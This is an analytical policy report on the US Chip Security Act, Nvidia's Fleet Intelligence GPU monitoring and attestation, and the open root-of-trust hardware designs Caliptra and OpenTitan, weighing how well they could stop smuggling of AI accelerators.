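When Reber recommended optional software in August 2025, Congress was already considering a bill to require a location check on exported accelerators. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had introduced the Chip Security Act on May 8, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later.

### What the May 2025 bill would require

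The bill covers the advanced AI chips on the US export-control list and computers that contain them. Cotton's version, the U.S. Congress's *Chip Security Act* (2025), defines a "chip security mechanism" as any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". This definition doesn't specify what the mechanism has to do, so a location check, a licence that expires or a seal on the server's case would all qualify.

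The bill gives the work to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department runs US export controls.

| Time limit | What the Secretary would have to do |
|---|---|
| 180 days after the bill becomes law | Require a location check on covered chips before export, and require licence holders to report chips that have moved, changed hands or suffered tampering |
| 1 year | Study further mechanisms with the Secretary of Defense and report to Congress |
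| 2 years | Begin yearly reviews of newly developed mechanisms |
| 2 years after the study ends | Require any further mechanisms that the study found appropriate |

The location check must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. Designing a new accelerator takes years, so a chipmaker could meet a 180-day deadline only with software or firmware for existing chips. The Secretary could also check chips' locations directly and keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

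The study matters more for the dispute over kill switches. It has to cover ways to prevent tampering, ways to verify what kind of work a chip is doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. For each method, the Secretary would have to estimate the cost, the effect on the chip's performance, the risk of new vulnerabilities, and how much an adversary would have to spend to defeat it at scale.

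Modifying a smuggled chip's functionality could mean slowing it down, removing a feature or stopping it altogether. The bill therefore doesn't require a kill switch, but it would let the Commerce Department require one later without another vote in Congress. That gives Nvidia some reason to worry, although the department would first have to send Congress a justification.

No clause requires vendors to publish code or forbids them to, so a vendor could comply fully with closed firmware. The only instruction about secrecy is that the Secretary must "prioritize confidentiality" when requiring further mechanisms. It comes under the heading "Privacy", so it probably refers to customers' data rather than vendors' firmware.

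### What the House committee changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The Lobby News' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the vote as 42 to 0.

The new version of the Chip Security Act keeps the old definition but adds examples. The first, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site. Another is a signal from the chip that lets someone check its location. According to Rehman, the Commerce Department would choose from about four options, and any one would be enough.

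The main requirement is also looser. It replaces the location check with a requirement that each exported chip have a mechanism allowing "reliable verification", as far as is practicable, of whether someone has illegally diverted it. If the department accepted audits, inspectors could check chips against lists of serial numbers, and nobody would have to change the chips. NVIDIA says it already checks customers' sites after delivery. Neither the new definition nor the new requirement calls for disabling chips or publishing code.

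Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that predictable inspections give operators a chance to hide evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits. The objection is sound, although an operator who had sold GPUs to a smuggler would need to bring others in before the visit to make up the count. Borrowed or fake GPUs might fool an inspector who only counted, but they would be less likely to fool one who collected a signed attestation report from each GPU, since every recent Nvidia data-centre GPU has its own secret key. Attestation would therefore make audits more effective without requiring a new firmware function.

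The committee also extended the first deadline from 180 days to a year. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the chipmakers' trade association, led to the longer deadlines. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up text dated July 15, 2025, already has "180 days" struck out and replaced with "one year". The draft predates the association's best-known objection to the bill by eight months, so any pressure behind the change must have come before that objection. The draft still required location verification, so the committee loosened that wording later.

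### The bill's place in the 2027 defence package

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so supporters of other bills often try to attach them to it. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the 2027 act. China's government called the US measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the defence bill that month, 216 to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

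Of the other two measures, the AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A ban on legal sales would probably make smuggling more profitable, which makes tracking more important to the package.

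Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that he gave it on December 3, having never before signalled support. The bill's prospects had already improved in the autumn, when allegations about Huang's relationship with a former executive of an Nvidia customer drew new attention to smuggling.

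As of December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to include the three measures but had not released the final text, which Faisal expected within days. Faisal describes the tracking measure as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If that is accurate, negotiators have kept the House committee's option of checking either the chip or the building. Both chambers must still pass the package, and the final wording will determine whether the law leads to any new code on chips.

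### What chipmakers said about feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, publicly opposed the bill. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review in November. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, Nvidia's representatives had been helping Foster with technical questions, and their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

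This account relies solely on Foster's memory of private conversations, and Foster wants the bill to pass. But it fits what Nvidia has done. The company announced its own monitoring tool three months before the association's letter, and about two weeks after Foster's interview it said it would require some foreign customers to use the tool. Nvidia would now find it hard to argue that it could not build a location check.

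The association may still have been right about other companies. It represents many chipmakers, some of whose products may lack a unique key or a way to sign reports. A check can also be easy to build but hard to protect from an owner who wants to cheat. Foster's account does not suggest that Nvidia's representatives thought the measures would defeat a determined smuggler.

Some opponents accept that a location check is possible but think it would be dangerous. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that such checks would give attackers new ways into systems that depend on American chips. The bill's May 2025 text requires the Secretary to study the security risks of any further mechanisms, but not those of the location check that comes first. The risk is smaller for a program that only sends readings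 out than for one that accepts commands. Under the committee's version, the department could avoid the risk entirely by choosing audits.

Nvidia evidently also opposes restrictions because they reduce its sales. Faisal reports that in 2025 the company, with White House support, worked to remove an earlier export measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence package. At the December hearing its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to fight it. The Act would have given American buyers priority and put nothing inside the chip, so fear of backdoors can't explain that campaign.

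At the same hearing, Huang told Scott that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Nvidia and the bill's sponsors therefore agree that smuggling is a problem, but they differ over whether and how the law should require chipmakers to solve it.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia's own answer is Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring data-centre GPUs. When Nvidia announced it in December 2025, the company called it "opt-in" and "customer-installed", and repeated that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

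Most of its functions have nothing to do with smuggling. Operators use it to find overheating GPUs, failing memory, idle machines and servers with mismatched drivers. But it also checks whether each GPU is genuine and runs unaltered firmware, which a location check needs too. NVIDIA describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server and enrols the server with Nvidia's service.
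2. The agent collects readings such as temperature, power use and errors from the GPUs, the server and its network links, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud. It can read settings but can't change them.
3. Once a day, or when the operator asks, the agent requests measurements from each GPU. The GPU provides them with a signature that anyone can trace back to Nvidia's root of trust.
4. The agent sends this signed evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which Nvidia runs.
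5. The attestation service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia produces when it builds the GPU's start-up firmware. It then reports a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence.
6. The operator sees the result on a dashboard and can download it as a report. US export officials could ask for such evidence in an audit.

An operator who altered the agent could not turn a fail into a pass by editing the measurements, because the GPU's signature would no longer match them.

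Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, including the H100 and H200, but its attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. For Hopper, it has to rely on readings from its agent, which runs on a computer the server's owner controls.

#### Estimating the location

The dashboard groups servers by the site where the operator enrolled them, so the grouping doesn't show whether they have since moved. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Nvidia also uses the servers' readings and communication delays to judge whether GPUs are where they should be.

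The time a chip takes to reply to a server can show that the chip is nearby but can't prove that it is far away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, whatever replied is no more than 750 kilometres away. A GPU in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least about 17 milliseconds. Its owner can slow the reply but can't get it below that limit. A GPU in Kuala Lumpur may also reply slowly because the network is busy.

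The timed reply has to come from the GPU itself and include a signature over a fresh random number. Otherwise a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer for a GPU in Shenzhen. Nvidia's description of the tool mentions signed evidence about firmware but not about location, so outsiders can't tell how well it resists this trick.

Even a genuine reply gives only a rough position. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Two data centres on opposite sides of the strait between Singapore and Malaysia can be closer together than that. But this accuracy is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, which is what US export officials mostly care about.

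#### Which parts are open

| Part | What outsiders can check | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and the attestation software it uses | The source code | The operator, who could also alter it |
| GPU firmware that takes and signs measurements | Only its output, since the source is closed | Nvidia |
| Reference values | The values, but not the firmware source behind them | Nvidia |
| Attestation service | The result for each GPU, but not what code Nvidia's servers run | Nvidia |
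| Cloud service that assesses location | Its reports | Nvidia |

Nvidia published the agent's source code so that customers could audit it. They can read what data it collects, or have it write a sample to their own disk before sending anything. This addresses the fear that a monitoring tool might secretly copy a company's work. Nvidia can therefore accept open code for at least one function that reports on its chips to an outsider, and apparently sees a benefit in it.

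But the agent is the easiest part for a vendor to open. It runs on the server's own processor, contains none of the scheduling or power management code that rivals might want to study, and depends on tools that Nvidia had already published. Nvidia can also let owners change it, because the evidence that matters comes from the GPU. A location check that owners could not alter would have to rely partly on closed firmware, and foreign governments can't learn what that firmware does from the agent's published code.

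Nvidia also judges the results, as it does in other attestation checks on its GPUs. A Chinese or European regulator that suspected Nvidia of working secretly with Washington would therefore have little reason to trust a passing result. The regulator could run its own verifier using Nvidia's published software, but it would still have to get the reference values from Nvidia.

### Why a smuggler can ignore it

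A smuggler can avoid an opt-in tool by not installing it. An operator who has installed it can uninstall it or disconnect the server from the internet. A GPU that has stopped reporting might be in China, but it might also be broken, in storage or behind a new firewall. Since the agent only reads data, it can't slow down or stop a GPU that is in the wrong country.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the opt-in tool compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States, though it has not said when the requirement starts. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

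The requirement binds the customer but doesn't change the chip. If a neocloud in Malaysia buys 1,000 GPUs and only 940 report, Nvidia can ask what happened to the other 60, inspect the site and refuse to sell the company any more. That should deter a company that wants to stay in business, but it won't deter a front company that plans to buy once and disappear. The missing 60 would keep working wherever they were.

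Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that the number is growing. But the announced requirement doesn't cover resellers or companies that don't rent out GPUs, and smugglers can also buy through those.

Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, according to Newsroom America. The licence would be checked before the chip could connect. Foster has not published the details. If a GPU needed the government's permission to run, the licence would amount to a kill switch. If the check applied only when the GPU joined a network, an owner might avoid it by running the GPU in isolation, though developers need networks of many GPUs to train the largest models.

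Such a law would make closed firmware a bigger problem for honest buyers, because a faulty licence check could stop their GPUs and they could not examine the code.

### Easier export licences as a reward

Congress could also reward chipmakers for adding a check. Cotton's bill opens with a statement that better detection of smuggling could allow "increased flexibility in export controls", letting more countries get larger shipments with less paperwork. The bill would require yearly reviews that include any recommendations for relaxing the rules on chips with approved mechanisms.

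This text doesn't guarantee the reward, because the Secretary would only recommend changes, which nobody would have to adopt. A vendor could spend money on a mechanism and still wait just as long for its licences. A firmer promise, such as approval within 30 days for chips that passed a specified test, would give the vendor a definite benefit to plan for.

There seems to be demand for such a deal. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the changes were "another hurdle". But he said that if promising to use Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, helped customers get approval,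 "we're going to do it".

One reseller's view is limited evidence, but it casts some doubt on Nvidia's claim that built-in controls would drive foreign customers away. Easier licences won't persuade customers everywhere, though. China has little reason to want a chip that proves its location to the US government, and if the AI Overwatch Act becomes law, Nvidia won't be able to get a licence to sell Blackwell GPUs there for at least 18 months, even if they have location checks.

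Rewards could also encourage weak designs, because a vendor would want the cheapest mechanism that qualified. The department would have to distinguish good mechanisms from those that merely looked good. It could make the reward depend on publishing the mechanism's source code with a reproducible build, so that buyers and independent researchers could also look for faults. Cotton's bill includes no such condition.

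This kind of condition would probably be easier to defend in court than an order to publish existing firmware. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that a company had no claim to compensation for secrets it submitted knowing that the government might disclose them, because it submitted them voluntarily in return for permission to sell its products. A chipmaker would also have a choice, since it could keep its code closed and apply for licences in the ordinary way if it considered the code too valuable to publish.

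## Open root-of-trust designs: Caliptra and OpenTitan

Nvidia has already helped to publish the design of one security-critical part of a data-centre chip. In October 2022 it joined AMD, Google and Microsoft in announcing Caliptra, a root of trust that chipmakers can build into processors, GPUs and storage drives. The companies launched it through the Open Compute Project, an industry group whose members share designs for data-centre hardware. CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation group for open chip designs, now looks after the code. Anyone can read Caliptra's RTL, read-only boot program and firmware, and build them into a chip under the Apache 2.0 licence.

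Nvidia, AMD and Intel do not appear to have published this layer of their current accelerators, so Caliptra is a good test of whether chipmakers will open this kind of code, and on what conditions.

### How Caliptra works

Caliptra is a small computer inside a larger chip, with its own processor, memory and cryptographic circuits. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the version 2.1 specification, requires a dedicated microcontroller that the rest of the chip can reach only through defined interfaces. Software on an accelerator's main processors can send Caliptra requests but can't read Caliptra's keys or change its code.

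#### The device secret and the keys

Each chip has its own random number, called the unique device secret. The factory stores it in encrypted form in fuses, which nobody can reset. When the chip powers up, Caliptra's hardware decrypts the number with a key built into the circuits, derives the chip's first identity key from it, and erases the number at once. Caliptra's boot program can select which key the hardware uses but has no access to the key, so a bug in that program should not leak it. Publishing the RTL does not reveal the secret either, because each vendor adds its own decryption key to the finished design and each chip has a different number.

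Caliptra then derives a series of keys, following an industry standard called DICE:

1. The first identity key depends only on the device secret. The vendor certifies it in the factory, and it never changes.
2. The second identity key also depends on up to two random values that the owner can burn into fuses after delivery. A thief who copied the device secret in the factory could not work out this key.
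3. The third key also depends on the hash of the first firmware that Caliptra loads, and on whether anyone has switched on the chip's debugging functions.
4. The fourth key also depends on the hash of Caliptra's main firmware.

Each key signs a certificate for the next one, so a verifier can trace the fourth key back to the vendor. In simplified form, Caliptra calculates the secret value behind each firmware key like this:

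*next value* = HMAC(*current value*, *hash of the next code*)

HMAC is a kind of hash that also takes a secret input, so nobody can compute the result from the code alone. If Caliptra's main firmware were the single word "hello", the chip would derive the same fourth key at every start. If an attacker ran "Hello" instead, the chip would derive a different key, and that key's certificate would contain the hash of "Hello". The attacker could sign reports, but not with the genuine firmware's key.

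Caliptra runs its own firmware only if the vendor has signed it, and it also checks for a signature from the chip's owner. If the chip's fuses hold a fingerprint of the owner's key, Caliptra won't run firmware without that owner's signature, so the vendor can't install an update alone. Otherwise, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware file and identifies it in its reports, so a verifier can see whose key was used. The scheme doesn't support a third signature from a regulator.

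#### Measurements and reports

Most of an accelerator's firmware runs elsewhere on the chip, and Caliptra keeps a record of it. It has 32 registers for this purpose, each 384 bits long. Some hold the hash of the code now running. Others are cumulative, and firmware can add to them but not overwrite them:

*new value* = hash(*old value*, *new measurement*)

Each value depends on all the measurements before it, so nobody can delete an entry without changing the result. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of two chips that update their firmware without restarting. One goes from version A to B to C, and the other goes straight from A to C. Both end up running C, but if B had a security hole, an attacker may have used it to tamper with the first chip. The two chips' cumulative registers differ, so a verifier can tell which one ran B.

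To check a chip remotely, the verifier sends it a fresh random number, which stops the owner from sending an old report. Caliptra signs the number and returns it with the chain of certificates. The verifier checks the vendor's certificate first, then the hash of the first firmware, then the hash of the main firmware. It can also replay a log of past updates to check that they produce the cumulative value. The log can be stored in ordinary memory because a false entry would produce the wrong value.

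Caliptra is not designed to resist every attack that a governance mechanism might face. CHIPS Alliance treats attacks that involve opening the chip's package as out of scope, and it strongly recommends defences against voltage glitches but does not require them. A cloud company can keep attackers away from its chips by guarding its buildings, but a smuggler who has the chips could try both kinds of attack.

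### Passive mode and subsystem mode

Version 1 of Caliptra worked only in what CHIPS Alliance calls passive mode, in which the host chip's own read-only code controls the start-up sequence. That code waits until Caliptra is ready, then hashes each piece of firmware and deposits the hash with Caliptra before running the firmware. Caliptra can hold eight hashes before its own main firmware starts. If the host chip has more to deposit before then, it must switch attestation off until the next full restart.

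A vendor can therefore keep its existing boot code and add Caliptra to record what firmware runs. Axiado, which makes chips that manage servers, does this. Its own Secure Vault handles secure start-up, updates and recovery, while Caliptra measures the Secure Vault's firmware before it runs.

Passive mode is weak because Caliptra records whatever hashes the host chip sends. CHIPS Alliance lists false measurements from the host as a possible attack but gives no countermeasure in its table of attacks. A verifier still has to trust the vendor's boot code, which the vendor can keep closed.

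Version 2 added subsystem mode, in which Caliptra itself decides which firmware may start:

1. Caliptra and a second processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), start from read-only memory.
2. Another controller on the circuit board sends in Caliptra's firmware. Caliptra checks its signatures, measures it and starts it.
3. Caliptra receives and checks a signed manifest covering the chip's other firmware.
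4. Caliptra checks the MCU's firmware, places it in the MCU's memory and allows it to run.
5. The MCU fetches the remaining firmware and asks Caliptra to authorise each piece.

The MCU exists because different chips, such as GPUs and storage drives, need different steps to set their clocks and start their circuits, and no shared design could include them all. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* offers reference software that vendors extend with their own start-up code. It includes a small operating system that isolates programs from one another. The Apache 2.0 licence does not require vendors to publish what they add, so a chip could have a fully open Caliptra core and closed code on its MCU. Any governance code would more naturally run on the MCU than in the core.

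#### How large it is

*Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, reports that the complete version 2.1 subsystem has 1,640,145 logic gates. About 62% of them do cryptography or handle keys. In the block-by-block count in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025), a single accelerator for signatures designed to withstand quantum computers uses 521,368 gates, nearly a third of the total. The MCU's processor uses 131,826, or 8%.

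Caliptra's logic comes to about 6.6 million transistors, using the common rule of thumb of four transistors per gate. Its working memory of nearly 600 kilobytes adds about 29 million, at six transistors per bit. Together they would make up about 0.04% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, so chip area is not a serious reason for a GPU maker to leave Caliptra out.

### Why four competitors agreed to publish it

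Caliptra seems to have started with requests from two large customers. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written shortly after the launch, reports that Microsoft and Google each wanted a different root of trust in the chips they designed and bought. AMD received both requests and tried to get its customers to agree on one design. SemiAnalysis says Nvidia joined later than the other three, although the Open Compute Project credits all four with defining Caliptra.

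A chipmaker that served both customers separately would have had to build, test and maintain two versions of the same function. In *Hardware Makers Standardize Server Chip Security With Caliptra*, Shah (2022) reports that Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, said the industry had been heading towards "bifurcated solutions" that were good for nobody.

Cloud companies had their own reasons to want a single design. A server contains processors, network chips and drives from many suppliers, and a cloud company has to check that all of them run genuine firmware. If every supplier's root of trust works differently, it needs a different check for each. Russinovich, the technology chief of Microsoft's cloud business, linked the demand for consistency and transparency to confidential computing. Customers of confidential computing services have more reason to trust a design they can inspect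 than a supplier's private assurance.

None of the four companies expected to win sales by having a better root of trust than the others. Google's Andrés Lagar-Cavilla called security "a base requirement, not a differentiator" in a talk (Lagar-Cavilla (2022), in *Setting the Security Standard*). Most of Caliptra's circuits implement public cryptographic standards, so reading them would not help AMD make a faster GPU than Nvidia's, though reading Nvidia's scheduler might. The founders also wrote the design for publication, so they avoided the legal work of checking old code for other companies' intellectual property.

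Companies that share a design can also share the work of reviewing it. Huffman and Prewitt (2024) complained in a conference talk that suppliers' ways of protecting encrypted drives vary in quality, that auditing them "is a chore", and that fixing them after installation is extremely hard. They described one faulty arrangement in which an attacker could extract the secret that protects a drive's encryption key, for example through a debugging port. When many chips use the same code, one published review can serve all of them. An example is NCC Group's *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023), which Microsoft commissioned.

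These explanations come mostly from the companies themselves, and companies seldom mention a joint project's drawbacks when they announce it. But the explanations fit the companies' commercial interests, because Caliptra required the founders to reveal few secrets and gave two of the world's largest chip buyers something they had asked for.

The same buyers would probably not ask for a licence check. Attestation helps Microsoft and Google reassure their own customers, but a licence check could stop their GPUs from working. If a law required one anyway, they would have good reason to demand the code.

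Large buyers can also make their own hardware more open. In spring 2026 Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* announced the release of the firmware for a chip that guards encryption keys in every new Azure server. Microsoft said outside checks were especially important to regulated industries and to governments that want control over their cloud services. These customers share some of the worries of a foreign government that buys American accelerators.

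### The rules that keep Caliptra small

CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra's scope "deliberately minimalistic". A narrow design is easier for competitors to agree on, reuse in different products and publish. CHIPS Alliance also intends vendors to adopt the RTL and firmware "as-is, without modification". The benefit of shared review depends on this, because reviewers of the public code learn little about a version a vendor has changed.

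According to SemiAnalysis, the founders also ruled out proprietary forks, modified versions of the firmware that a vendor keeps to itself. SemiAnalysis quotes Bryan Kelly, a Microsoft engineer who helped lead the project, as saying that good security technologies often get worse when managers find other things to put inside the protected area. Hemaprabhu Jayanna, a director of product security at AMD, said "Caliptra is not a landing pad for vendor 'value adds'".

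The licence does not enforce any of this. Apache 2.0 allows anyone to change the code, and Shah (2024) reports in *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* that chipmakers could modify Caliptra for free. The four founding companies have more control over the name. They form the technical committee, which settles major technical questions by a three-quarters vote and decides who may use the trademark, according to CHIPS Alliance's slide presentation *Caliptra*. A vendor could sell a chip with an altered version, but the committee could refuse to let the vendor use the Caliptra name. A customer that had asked for Caliptra could then reject the chip.

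If each of Caliptra's four founders has one vote, any three can outvote the fourth, so Nvidia alone could neither block nor force a change to Caliptra.

The slides also describe Caliptra as "customizable by integrators", which seems to contradict the rule against modification. Both can be true if the core stays the same on every chip and vendors put their own code on the MCU. That division is clearer in version 2 than it was in 2022.

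However, the founders have expanded Caliptra beyond the scope they first described. Version 1.0 covered identity, measurement and attestation, and SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that chip designers would not need to add functions for updates and recovery. Version 2.0 brought those functions into the subsystem. Version 2.1 added L.O.C.K., which manages the keys of encrypted drives and which Microsoft developed with Google and three drive makers, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025). The programme CHIPS Alliance (2026) published for an October 2026 conference includes a talk on version 2.2, which can receive its firmware over USB, and another on a proposal to have Caliptra supply encryption keys to circuits throughout the host chip.

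All of these additions concern security, and large buyers wanted at least some of them. The founders' refusal to add other functions therefore seems to be a judgement rather than a fixed rule. But a usage meter or a licence check would limit what buyers can do with their own chips, and the founders could cite Jayanna's and Kelly's statements as a reason to keep either out of the core.

### Whether Microsoft and Google require it

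In 2022, after speaking to a few engineers, SemiAnalysis wrote that Microsoft and Google would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in all the processing, networking and storage-control chips in their data centres. This was a stronger claim than any of the companies made. If it were true, Nvidia would eventually have to put Caliptra in its GPUs or lose two very large customers.

At the launch, executives from Microsoft and Google did not say whether or when their own cloud services would use Caliptra, Shah reported. In April 2024 Lagar-Cavilla told Shah that Google was building Caliptra into its own chips and working with suppliers to ensure that their processors, GPUs and drives included it. Suppliers might well treat this as a requirement. But neither company appears to have published a purchasing rule, so outsiders can't tell which chips any requirement would cover, when it would start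 or whether suppliers could get an exception.

The buyers' influence is easiest to see in storage. According to Stenfort's *OCP Storage Project Update* (2025), Dell, Google, HPE, Meta and Microsoft back a shared specification for data-centre solid-state drives. Google and Microsoft also worked on L.O.C.K. with Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, which sell them drives. L.O.C.K. is part of Caliptra, so a drive maker that adopts it must also build in Caliptra.

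Drives from different makers are largely interchangeable, so a large buyer can switch if one maker refuses. Nvidia's GPUs are much harder to replace because so much AI software depends on CUDA. Microsoft and Google have kept buying them, although nobody seems to have shown that those GPUs contain Caliptra. Either the requirement does not cover Nvidia's GPUs, or it has not yet taken effect, or it never existed in the form SemiAnalysis described. SemiAnalysis was probably right that the two companies would press their suppliers, but it was too confident that the pressure would reach every chip.

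### Which chips contain Caliptra

The expected date for the first products with Caliptra has slipped. In 2022 Google and Microsoft were aiming to have it in their own chips in 2024, with AMD following soon after, according to SemiAnalysis. When version 1.0 was finished in April 2024, Shah expected the first chips in 2026. In October 2025 Bryankel wrote that there had been "broad adoption" of Caliptra but did not name any chips.

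The best-documented Caliptra products are small chips that monitor and restart servers, rather than the processors that do the servers' main work. Axiado announced Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its server-management chips. The *AST2700 Enablement Guide*, a tutorial by an outside developer, describes ASPEED's AST2700, a chip of the same kind, as having a Caliptra root of trust. Neither source shows how many servers use these chips with Caliptra switched on. Antmicro's *Caliptra* lists both companies as members of the project's community, along with Marvell, Nuvoton and ScaleFlux, but a company can be a member without selling a chip that contains the design.

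| Company | What it has said or planned | Public evidence of a finished chip |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Building Caliptra into its own chips and asking suppliers to include it | No named chip |
| Microsoft | Aimed for its own chips in 2024 and later claimed broad adoption | No named chip |
| AMD | Planned to follow soon after 2024 | No named chip |
| Nvidia | Helped to found the project and sits on its technical committee | No named GPU |
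| Axiado | Offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option | The company's own announcement |
| ASPEED | Takes part in the project | An outside tutorial on the AST2700 |

Nvidia does not appear to have said that any of its GPUs contains Caliptra. Its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs rely on its own closed Foundation Security Processor. Nvidia is nevertheless active in the Caliptra project. CHIPS Alliance listed two Nvidia employees for a panel on managing AI servers at the October 2026 conference, but did not name any Nvidia chip that contains Caliptra.

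A vendor could include Caliptra without advertising it, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that it is absent. The certificates that Caliptra creates for itself contain fixed names, such as "Caliptra 1.0 LDevID", so a GPU's owner could search for those names in the certificates that come with the GPU's attestation report. Not finding them would not rule Caliptra out, because a vendor could use it internally and show outsiders different certificates.

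Nvidia has therefore shown that it will help design and govern an open root of trust, but not that it will rely on one in the products that matter most for AI governance. Its role in Caliptra weakens one possible defence of closed firmware, that publishing a root of trust would make it unsafe, since Nvidia could hardly believe that and keep its seat on the committee. It could still say that its existing security processor is tied to designs it wants to protect, or that it has no reason to risk replacing a working root of trust.

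### OpenTitan

OpenTitan has got further than Caliptra in one respect, because people can buy a named product containing the finished chip. OpenTitan is a complete security chip that sits on a circuit board, whereas Caliptra is a block inside another chip. Google publicly launched OpenTitan in 2019, and the non-profit company lowRISC maintains it.

A large buyer, Google, was also behind OpenTitan. Google had used ready-made security chips in its devices since 2009. By 2014 it had decided that only investing in its own root of trust would give it enough assurance, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). Selling security chips is not Google's main business, so it had little to lose by letting others copy the design. It also hoped to have several suppliers of the same chip, which is easier to arrange when no single supplier owns the design.

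OpenTitan's history shows why announcements shouldn't be treated as products. EP&T published *First open-source silicon project reaches commercial availability* (2024) in February 2024. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chipmaker, started making the production version a year later, when samples were available for laboratory tests and Google expected larger quantities that spring. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced only in March 2026 that Chromebooks on sale contained the chip. The project had taken seven years by then, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks*.

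Google also said in March that it was preparing OpenTitan for its data centres and expected to deploy it there later in 2026. It does not appear to have confirmed the deployment since. The Chromebooks are evidence that a company can manufacture and sell an open security chip, but they are not evidence about AI servers.

The project's record also counters the suspicion that open chip designs are amateurish. Google reports that more than 40,000 tests run on the design every night and cover over 90% of its code and functions. More than 275 people have contributed. Some of the design's circuits are now going into Caliptra, so the two projects share some of the testing work.

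#### Why a governance chip would need changes

OpenTitan's designers wanted to give owners more control, so its ownership-transfer function lets a new owner take charge of the chip's firmware without needing anyone else to sign each update. A company that worries about depending on its supplier would welcome this. On a governance chip, though, a smuggler could use it to install firmware without the location check. Anyone who adapted OpenTitan for governance would have to restrict this function, but the published code would at least let owners see which powers they had lost.

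The chip's position on the board is another problem. CHIPS Alliance notes that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can get round a separate security chip, for example by inserting a device into the wiring. Smugglers have physical access to every server they smuggle. This is a strong reason to put a root of trust inside the accelerator, as Caliptra's designers intend, but doing so requires the accelerator vendor's cooperation.

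#### The parts that stayed closed

Google described the production chip in 2025 as having a "fully transparent design and origin". That is accurate for its digital logic but too generous for the whole chip. A manufacturer needs several other things to turn RTL into silicon:

- **Foundry libraries.** The factory that makes a chip supplies detailed layouts for its basic gates, matched to its own manufacturing process. Foundries normally provide these under confidentiality agreements.
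- **Memory.** The blocks that store data, including flash memory and fuses, also depend on the manufacturing process and usually come from the foundry or a specialist supplier.
- **Analogue blocks.** These circuits work with continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros. They generate clock signals, monitor the power supply and produce the electrical noise from which the chip makes random numbers.

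OpenTitan's public code includes interfaces and simulation models for such parts, which let outsiders test the logic around them, but it omits the layouts that went to the factory. Caliptra has the same gap, because CHIPS Alliance leaves foundry parts, analogue circuits and physical defences to each vendor. CHIPS Alliance's slides show the memory, fuses and noise source in a wrapper around the open core.

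These parts can matter for security. If someone rigged the noise source to produce predictable numbers, an attacker might be able to guess the chip's keys even if the published RTL was entirely correct. Without the foundry's layouts, inspectors would also find it much harder to compare a finished chip with its RTL under a microscope.

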